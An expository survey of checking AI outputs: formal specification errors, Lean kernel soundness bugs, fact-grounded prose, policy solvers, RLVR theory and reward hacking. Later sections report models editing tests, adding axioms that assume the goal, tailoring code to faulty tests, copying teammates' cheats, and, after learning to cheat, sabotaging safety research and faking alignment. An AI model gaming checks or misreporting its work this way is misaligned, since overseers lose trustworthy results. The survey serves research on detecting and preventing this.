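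Experts leave such gaps too. The developers of IronFleet, a distributed system, proved it correct against a specification that did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification, as Silva, Amaral and colleagues recount in *DafnyCert* (2026).

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) measured how often reference specifications are wrong in CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a model reads a description in English, writes a formal specification, and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. The researchers asked three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, to report any task that an error made impossible. The agents flagged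 80 of the 161 references as contradicting the description or its test cases. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

Even among the 80 tasks with a sound reference, the Claude agent wrote an acceptable specification for 77 in its first two runs but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others were based on a different reading of the English, for example of how to handle inputs outside the normal range. When asked to list every reasonable reading, Claude produced 290 candidates for 105 tasks, of which 15 matched the reference. Agreement with one reference therefore underestimates how many specifications are acceptable. The agents themselves judged which specifications were acceptable, though the researchers inspected Claude's work.

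Amster and colleagues tried to detect mismatches by translating the specification back into English. One model describes what the specification guarantees without seeing the original requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to describe the specification as sorting even if it doesn't. A second model then compares the description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the specification as keeping every element except the last, and the second model flagged that it removed the wrong end.

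The method, called claimcheck, was tested on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Some pairs contained deliberate errors, and others had specifications reworded without a change of meaning. The score averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs caught. A single model that saw both the requirement and the specification scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language. With hints about harmless rewording and typical errors, it scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. Claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%.

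Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty pairs, while the single model with hints caught 95.9%, so claimcheck would be the worse choice where missed errors matter more than false alarms. A variant that also showed the second model the specification had almost no advantage over a single call with the strongest model tested.

DafnyCert checks specifications without using a language model to judge their meaning. It works on Dafny, a language in which programmers state conditions on a program's inputs and outputs and an automatic solver proves that the code meets them. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert generates a small program that calls the original twice with the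 same input. Dafny's solver uses only the original's specification, not its code. If the solver can prove that the two results are equal, the specification allows only one output for each permitted input.

To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert makes small changes to the code, keeps the altered programs that still pass verification, and runs them until one gives a different output from the original. One program was meant to count the rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too wide, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. A program returning 0 also passed, although the original returned 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with gaps of at most 1.

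Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. DafnyCert produced the evidence automatically for 91.3% of the full set, and the group supplied the rest separately. In one part of the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

A strong specification can still be wrong. The specification for removing the last element instead of the first would count as strong, because it determines the output completely. A weak specification may be what the user wants, for instance when any shortest route will do. DafnyCert shows how much of the output a specification leaves undetermined, while claimcheck tests whether the specification matches the user's request, so a developer could reasonably use both.

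### Whether models exploit the gap

If one model writes both the formal statement and its proof, it could choose a statement that is easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this. For each of 303 short logic problems, the models had to translate the premises and conclusion into Lean and then prove or refute the conclusion.

In some runs, Kim and colleagues told the model which answer to prove, and in separate runs they asked it to prove the opposite. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of the two proofs can succeed. On the larger set of 203 problems, excluding those with faulty premises or labels, each model proved both answers for at most four problems. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough did not significantly increase this number. When the models could not prove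 the assigned answer, they usually reported failure. The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming.

Results were worse when the researchers separated the two jobs, having the model write the formal statement first and then telling it to prove that statement without changing it. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Comparing the file before and after exposes this, and a tool such as SafeVerify would reject the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the statement but sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, an error that comparing the files can't detect. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading.

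These results are reassuring about the models and problems tested, but the problems were short and both models date from 2025. The language model that classified the errors also missed some mistranslations, including one that changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores. On the much harder Erdős problems, the AlphaProof Nexus agents did hide difficulties in unproved lemmas. A model trained to get proofs accepted may also behave differently from one merely asked to write them.

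### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel that accepts a proof of one contradiction can be made to accept a proof of anything. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let the kernel accept such a proof, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may have been written to cheat.

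Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of certain data-type definitions. Lean's front end makes this check, but a proof can bypass the front end. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

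This bug was more serious than the previous one, because it also got past Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge. The disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but the outdated version had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

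*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that both Claude and people who read the disproof could tell that it cheated. The post offers a bet that within a year a false proof will survive review by both humans and AI.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the episode as an argument against independent checkers. Lean stores each proof as an object that another program can recheck, which takes a lot of memory. In some other proof assistants, including Isabelle, the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create theorems, so they don't need to store the proofs. On 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He added that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

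Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further errors in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These errors were found by deliberate testing, not in false theorems that someone had tried to publish, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

Three more ways to prove a contradiction followed in August, all of which Selsam reported using OpenAI's internal models (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). Nanoda rejected the false proofs based on the first but accepted the one based on the second. The third was a memory error in the software that runs Lean's kernel, so it did not affect kernels that run on other software. The developers also stopped supporting old versions of an arithmetic library because these could give wrong results in rare cases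 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1*, 2026).

All three August exploits required a deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to have affected mathematicians' ordinary work. But a language model under pressure to produce an accepted proof is an untrusted source, and some models can now find such inputs. False acceptances can also arise outside the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a front-end bug let one tactic report success for proofs that the kernel had not properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for an AI prover relied on this bug.

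A second kernel helps most when its developers wrote it separately from the first. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because part of its code was adapted from Lean's own kernel. Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have the August bug that nanoda missed. The aim of lean4lean is to prove in Lean that a kernel correctly implements Lean's logic. That proof does not yet cover the part that contained the Collatz bug, and de Moura expects that completing it would have exposed the error.

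## Keeping prose consistent with computed facts

Most people want answers in ordinary sentences, even when a program could compute every fact in them. Designers keep these sentences consistent with the facts in two ways. With *insertion*, a program computes the facts first and the model may only refer to them. This guarantees the values in a sentence but not the words around them. With *claim testing*, the model writes freely, and software then extracts its claims, translates them into a formal language and tests each one against a database, a game engine or a logic solver. This can cover the whole sentence, but a language model usually does the extracting and translating, and it makes mistakes.

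### Inserting computed values

In the 1980s, programmers were already generating reports from hand-written templates with gaps for the data. Careful templates prevent false statements, but they take a lot of work, and the text they produce tends to sound robotic. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which a language model writes the template instead. The model receives the data as a JSON object and writes the name of a field wherever a value should go. In a basketball report, it writes `{{visitor.city}}`, and a parser replaces this with "Portland". The model can also write small calculations, such as the sum of a team's scores in the first two quarters.

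In a check of reports by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. With the references, readers could also hover over a number to see where it came from. In a test with 60 people, this cut the time needed to check a report by 20%, though people were no better at spotting errors.

The invented chess program could compute four fields for its position: the side with more material (White), the margin (a knight), the side with a threat (Black) and the number of moves to mate (two). If the model writes "`{{leader}}` is `{{margin}}` ahead", the parser produces "White is a knight ahead". But the model could also write "`{{leader}}` is `{{margin}}` behind", which would be false even though the values are correct. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A designer can remove it by having the program supply whole sentences that the model may place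 but not alter. "White is a knight ahead" and "Black threatens mate in two" are then as reliable as the code that computes them, but the prose becomes stiffer. The model still writes the text between these sentences, where it can add claims that no field supports, such as "so White is safe".

Many systems let the model read tool results and then write its own sentences. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In the chess experiments by Hebbar and colleagues, tools cut Claude Opus 4.7's error rate by only a third. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) describes an earlier model that, given engine output, correctly called a move good but then wrote something false about it.

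A model can also generalise too far from correct facts. In a sample from *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), OpenAI's o3 explains a winning move for Black, gives Black's answers to three White replies, and concludes that Black has stopped the attack "in every line". A program could insert those three lines and guarantee that each move is legal, but "every" also covers replies that aren't in the text.

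### Testing finished sentences

ACT-Eval, the chess commentary checker by Hebbar and colleagues, attaches to each claim the moves that lead to its position, since a claim may be true now and false two moves later. It then divides each claim into parts that tools can test. A second step tests the parts together and passes the claim only if every part is true and any stated connection between them holds. The tools matter, since an earlier evaluator that showed a language model some reference commentary and engine scores gave 4.9 out of 5 to a text in which two of the three main claims were false.

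The table applies both methods to the invented commentary, with one sentence added.

| Sentence | Insertion | Claim testing |
|---|---|---|
| White is a knight ahead. | Guaranteed if the program writes the whole sentence | Tested by counting pieces |
| Black threatens mate in two. | Guaranteed on the same condition | Tested by search |
| White is a knight ahead and can ignore Black's threat. | Only the first half guaranteed | Both halves tested, if the extractor finds both |
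| White's position is uncomfortable. | Not covered | Not covered |

Even an exact test can't guarantee that a sentence is true, because the program that extracts the claim from the sentence can make mistakes. Suppose a model commenting on a chess game writes "After the exchange on f6, White is a knight ahead", and the extractor drops the first five words. The checker then counts the pieces in the wrong position and may accept a false claim or reject a true one. For a sentence such as "the position is uncomfortable", the checker has no computed fact to compare it with. A designer can forbid such sentences, which makes the commentary dull, or allow them and label them as opinion.

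### Checking answers against written rules

The rules of chess are already available as code. A company's refund policy usually exists only in ordinary language, so software that checks a chatbot's answers against it has to translate both the policy and the answer. Amazon sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first turn the policy document into a set of logical rules, which the customer's experts can review. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver then decides between four cases:

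- The rules and premises imply the conclusion, so the answer is *valid*.
- They contradict it, so the answer is *invalid*.
- They leave it open, so the answer is *satisfiable*. The solver then gives one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.
- The premises themselves contradict the rules, so the situation is *impossible*.

In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can also buy credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents, but using them lowers the senior discount to 25%. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, the total is $37.50 less 40%, plus the fee and tax, which comes to $35.75. With 15 credits, it is $35.34. The solver therefore classifies the answer as satisfiable and returns the scenario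 with credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

To catch bad translations of an answer, the service has three language models translate it separately, and the solver tests whether the results are logically equivalent. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree.

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported "soundness" above 99% in an earlier version of the paper. Soundness here is a measured rate rather than a guarantee. An and colleagues define it as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. Of the 1,689 decisions in their test, 558 concerned answers that should not pass. The service wrongly approved 10 of these, so its soundness was 99.4%.

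The service did worse on other measures of the same test. It approved 179 answers, of which 169 were valid, a precision of 94.4%, but it approved only 14.9% of all the valid answers. Cook, who works at Amazon, described the service as able to "verify accuracy by up to 99%" in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026). Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4% on this benchmark.

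Amazon chose this measure because customers who run chatbots want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval, and they can pass unapproved answers to a human. A better chatbot would also raise precision, to about 99.4% if 95% of its answers were valid and the error rates stayed the same.

Much of the reduction in wrong approvals comes from comparing translations. With a single translation, the service wrongly approved 27 answers, about as many as the 30 approved by a panel of three language models that had to agree and didn't use a solver. Requiring three matching translations cut wrong approvals to 10, but also roughly halved the share of valid answers approved, from 28.0%. The service can also send its findings back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%,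 but the service itself did the approving, so this does not show how many of the revised answers were right.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), the solver produces the answer instead of checking one. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy once into a logic program and lists the facts the program needs. For each question, a smaller model extracts those facts, such as the weight of each bag, without seeing the policy. The solver then works out the decision, and ordinary code converts it into an answer. On airline baggage fees, the three largest of the four extraction models reached 94% to 100% accuracy. When those three answered directly with the whole policy in the prompt, none exceeded 38%.

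On income tax, accuracy was only 31% for all four models. This suggests that the errors came more from the translated rules, which all four shared, than from the extraction. Nair and colleagues did not check the translation separately, and they note that some of the programs have gaps. Formal rules can also expose ambiguity in the policy. In 94 of the 300 baggage cases, the solver found more than one permissible answer because the policy did not specify which bag was free, so the researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest. The solver did not consistently improve results on workplace conduct rules, where someone has to judge whether behaviour is safe.

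*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks what an agent does rather than what it writes. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and which of these could have influenced which others. Before the agent takes an action, such as cancelling a flight, a solver applies the policy's rules to this record and allows or blocks the action. People can write the rules themselves or have a language model translate them from the policy's text. For translated rules, Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in that text. These checks can reveal mistakes, but they don't prove the translation correct.

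In simulated customer service with three leading models, FORGE raised the average task completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The agents often recovered after a blocked action because FORGE returned the reason for the block. Its guarantee covers only the actions it intercepts. In these tests it did not check the agent's final message, so an agent blocked from issuing a refund could still tell the customer that the refund was coming.

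### Errors in translation

A sound solver can still give wrong results if it receives the wrong rules or facts. An and colleagues found an example in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The translation turned the first part into a rule without exceptions. Under the translated rules, a passenger whom the airline had refused to board was both entitled and not entitled to a refund, so the service reported the situation as impossible.

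After reviewers spent several hours correcting the translated rules, the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test contained only 18 wrong answers, and the reviewers had held back only about a third of the test cases while they worked.

Smaller models often fail to translate even single statements into logic. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to turn English into logical formulas. On a standard set of logic problems, its first attempt was equivalent to the reference formula 44% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was equivalent 55% of the time. They also found that the most common translation was more likely to be right than a randomly chosen one, which supports Amazon's practice of comparing several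 translations.

Agreement between models can still mislead when the sentence they translate is ambiguous. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example requirement: "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Models might translate this as requiring a security certificate, a certificate and a signed token, or any valid credential. If most of them choose "any valid credential", a majority vote adopts that reading, which may be too weak for a service that handles card payments.

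One method uses a solver to order the candidate formulas from strict to lenient. It starts with a strict formula that meets the requirement, then asks a language model whether the extra cases allowed by the next, more lenient formula would also meet it. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through, because a wrong no makes the final rule stricter than necessary. On 20 security requirements that experts assessed, majority voting chose an unsafe formula five times, while this method never did. On 152 further requirements, the researchers confirmed that the method made three unsafe choices. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

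Formal proof can rule out mismatches between a checker's code and its specification. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a formal specification of a policy in Lean, code that checks compliance with the policy, and a proof that the code matches the specification. People then need to review only the specification. The code still needs facts from the agent's text, and when a language model extracts them, the proof does not cover extraction errors.

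*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertain facts by using their probabilities in its reasoning. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a request being harmful, the solver uses that figure instead of treating the request as definitely harmful. In a test of chatbot safety, harmful requests got harmful help 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% when a language model judged the answers directly. But the system also refused or needlessly limited its help on 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the language model judge.

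### The narration gap

A language model often writes the final reply, and it can misreport the result even when the translation and the solver are both right. For example, a chess engine might confirm that Black threatens mate in two, and the model might then write that White faces no threat. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call this the *narration gap*. They gave five open models logical formulas with a solver's verified verdict on each, and had the models state the conclusion.

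Under neutral conditions, four models always reported the solver's verdict correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. In a separate test where the user pressed for the opposite answer, Llama contradicted the verdict 62% of the time, while gpt-oss-20B never did. When misleading text was planted in or beside the formula, the five models reversed the conclusion in 61% of trials. A warning in the prompt lowered this to 14%. In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so software that checked only the repeated verdict would have missed them. The largest of these models has about 20 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may do better.

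Huang and Deng recommend having ordinary code insert the conclusion. This prevents the stated conclusion from reversing the verdict whenever the verdict determines the answer, as it does for a yes-or-no question. If the model also writes an explanation, that text can still contradict the conclusion printed above it.

### Omissions and misleading selections

These checks examine only what the text contains, so a short, cautious text can pass while leaving out what the reader most needs. Hebbar and colleagues measured omissions by comparing the models' commentary with ideas from expert annotations of the same positions. Claude Opus 4.7 with tools did best, covering 58.3% of those ideas. For GPT-5.4, tools more than halved the error rate but left coverage at 44%. The measure is somewhat harsh, because sound ideas that the annotators didn't mention don't count.

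True sentences can also give a false impression together. Suppose White is a knight ahead but cannot stop Black's checkmate, and the program prints, "White is a knight ahead. White's king has castled. White controls the only open file." All three sentences could be true and pass every test, yet most readers would conclude that White is winning.

A designer can guard against some of this by requiring the text to include certain facts, such as any forced mate the engine finds. Software can also compare the text's overall verdict with the engine's. Hebbar and colleagues do this for the move under discussion, and they score how well the commentary identifies bad moves instead of counting correct verdicts. Of the 265 moves they scored, 224 were sound, so commentary that praised every move would be right 84.5% of the time without identifying any mistakes.

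Such rules cover only the facts the designer thought to require. For example, a refund chatbot could truthfully tell a customer that she is entitled to a refund and pass every check without mentioning that she must claim it by tomorrow.

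## Training a model against a checker

Most of the methods so far leave the model unchanged and act on its outputs. Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model, so that it writes acceptable answers more often even without the checker. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In theory, RLVR has the same accuracy ceiling as resampling with the same checker. In practice, accuracy can end up above or below that ceiling, depending more on which wrong answers the checker accepts than on how many.

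### The training loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using rewards from a checker, usually a program that compares an answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. Older reinforcement learning for language models used rewards from a second model trained on human preferences. According to Gupta and Joshi, the term RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular.

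*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. As in the loop outlined at the start, the checker gives each answer in a group a reward of 1 or 0, and the trainer makes the above-average answers more probable. GRPO weights each answer by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share s of the group passes, the advantage is √((1 − s)/s) for accepted answers and −√(s/(1 − s)) for rejected ones.

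When one answer in ten passes, its advantage is +3 and each failing answer's is −0.33, so a rare success counts heavily. When all the answers pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Trainers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model's distribution over outputs and π the trained model's. In its simplest form, training then tries to maximise

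(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure the effects of masking, and β sets how much drift costs.

### The optimum and its ceiling

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must gain exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. This means that r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every output y, where r(y) is its reward. Solving for π gives

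π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Since r is 0 or 1, every accepted output gains by the same factor relative to the rejected ones.

The earlier model is right 5% of the time. With a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, its pass rate before training is 9.75%. If β = 0.2, training multiplies the weight of every accepted answer, right or wrong, by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, and leaves the total weight of rejected answers at 90.25%. Rescaling the weights to sum to 100% gives the middle column of the table.

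| | Before training | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Limit as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 5.0% | 48.3% | 51.3% |
| Wrong, accepted | 4.75% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected | 90.25% | 5.9% | 0% |

Training raises the pass rate to about 94%, but the share of passing answers that are right is still 51%, the same checker's precision under resampling. As β approaches zero, the trained model's distribution becomes exactly the one rejection sampling would produce. Training makes it faster to get a passing answer, which now takes about one try instead of ten.

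GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor but not this conclusion. Mroueh proves that the pass rate of a model trained with GRPO settles above the starting model's, and in that analysis too, the probability of every accepted answer to a question rises by the same factor.

The example assumes that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same output, as unit tests normally do. If it instead accepted any wrong answer with 5% probability, independently at each check, wrong answers would receive an average reward of 0.05 and right answers would receive 1. Their weights would then grow by factors of 1.28 and 148, respectively. Accuracy at the optimum would be 86% and would approach 100% as β shrinks.

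*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes random errors of this sort. In its mathematical model, which has no drift penalty, the outcome depends only on whether the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it does, accuracy eventually approaches 100% and the errors only slow learning, but if it accepts wrong answers more often, accuracy falls to zero. An experiment that used artificially corrupted rewards to train a three-billion-parameter model to write Python showed the same reversal.

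Some models tolerate a great deal of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on competition mathematics with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the optimistic reading of such results, arguing that random reversals are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which make the same mistake every time, and that the "wrong" labels in another well-known experiment included many correct ones.

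### Why real training departs from the optimum

The formula for the optimum treats the probability of each output as separately adjustable. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so making an answer more probable for one question also changes its probability for other questions.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this effect with a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The model had about 100,000 parameters and solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the false positive rate never changed.

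Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, far below the 13% that would have remained at the optimum, and raised accuracy from 44% to 97%. Each wrong answer earned a reward on one problem but became less likely because the other 63 rejected it. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, no rejections made it less likely, and the share averaged 16% after training, with individual runs from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect of sharing.

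When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising the drift penalty β to 0.3 held the model to its original mix of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Li and colleagues had planted the wrong answers during earlier training, and they have not yet tested the idea on a large language model.

A checker that accepts wrong answers can also change how larger models work on a problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With a perfect checker, OLMo3-7B reached about 86% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%. The model opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but nearly every answer passed, so training did little to improve it further. When the word was "python", accuracy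 fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write imitation program code followed by an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the starting model produces the pattern and whether answers with the pattern are right more or less often than the model's other answers. A common pattern leads to collapse if answers with it are right less often, and to a plateau if they are right more often. A rare pattern whose answers are right less often tends to die out.

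The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. When this range was halved to cover only one side of the right answer, training still went worse, probably because the errors now all pulled the model in the same direction.

### Passing tests without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward through a gap in the checker instead of doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for it in puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so some models passed by listing each train's label instead of giving a rule. This happened with models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral,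 which were trained without it. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone does not prove that RLVR was the cause. However, Gupta and Joshi report that training a model against the same weak checker made its reward diverge from its true performance.

Honest passes are usually hard to tell from dishonest ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest passes impossible. It changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one task, a function must count certain numbers, and a test requires 3 where the description implies 2. The prompt includes instructions to follow the description and to stop if the tests are flawed, so a model whose program passes has violated them.

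GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when the researchers altered a single expected value, and 54% when they added a contradictory test. On short, self-contained problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote code tailored to the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating on the software projects with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

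Those models date from 2025. In a 2026 benchmark covered by Gupta and Joshi, 13 leading models did multi-step tasks with tools and exploited weaknesses in the grading between 0% and 22.3% of the time.

### How cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave elsewhere. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that had learned to exploit flawed training tasks sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable prevention was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but it no longer develops the wider misconduct.

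Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B on tasks from ImpossibleBench. Their prompts described the available exploits, so the experiment shows the effects of cheating but not how often models discover exploits on their own. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training. These models then scored worse on tests of misconduct, such as a scenario in which the model could gain influence by framing a colleague. With inoculation prompts, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

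The researchers also tried to teach the model the same message beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such exploits as helpful to developers. The model then gave favourable answers about cheating when asked, but after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. In a separate replication, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found low rates of misconduct, with error bars too wide to settle whether inoculation prompting works.

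Cheating can also spread between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to tailor their code to the tests. Agents could instead submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. Among these agents, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

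GPT-5.6 Terra was less susceptible. Its cheating rate rose from 17% when it saw no cheat to 58% when it saw one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that these rankings may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. This may be partly because a visible cheat shows agents a working method, whatever its label. The label still had some effect, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Keeping rejected work in a shared record is therefore risky, and training new models on accepted work could make the habit permanent,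 though Vaid did not test this.

### Better tests and outside audits

Hiding the tests from the agent reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents use test results to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from altering the tests, but agents could still tailor their code to them. As with repair loops, a compromise is to hide only some of the tests. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes the hidden ones.

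Gupta and Joshi report that closing loopholes in the graders of the tool-use benchmark cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks solved. In a study of programming tasks, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. Repairs also need checking. In one audit, 61.9% of the new tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

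Which errors a developer repairs also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many wrong acceptances, so counting the checker's errors would not have distinguished them. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the checker stopped accepting the wrong answer shared by all problems, and 90.9% when it stopped accepting the scattered wrong answers instead. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

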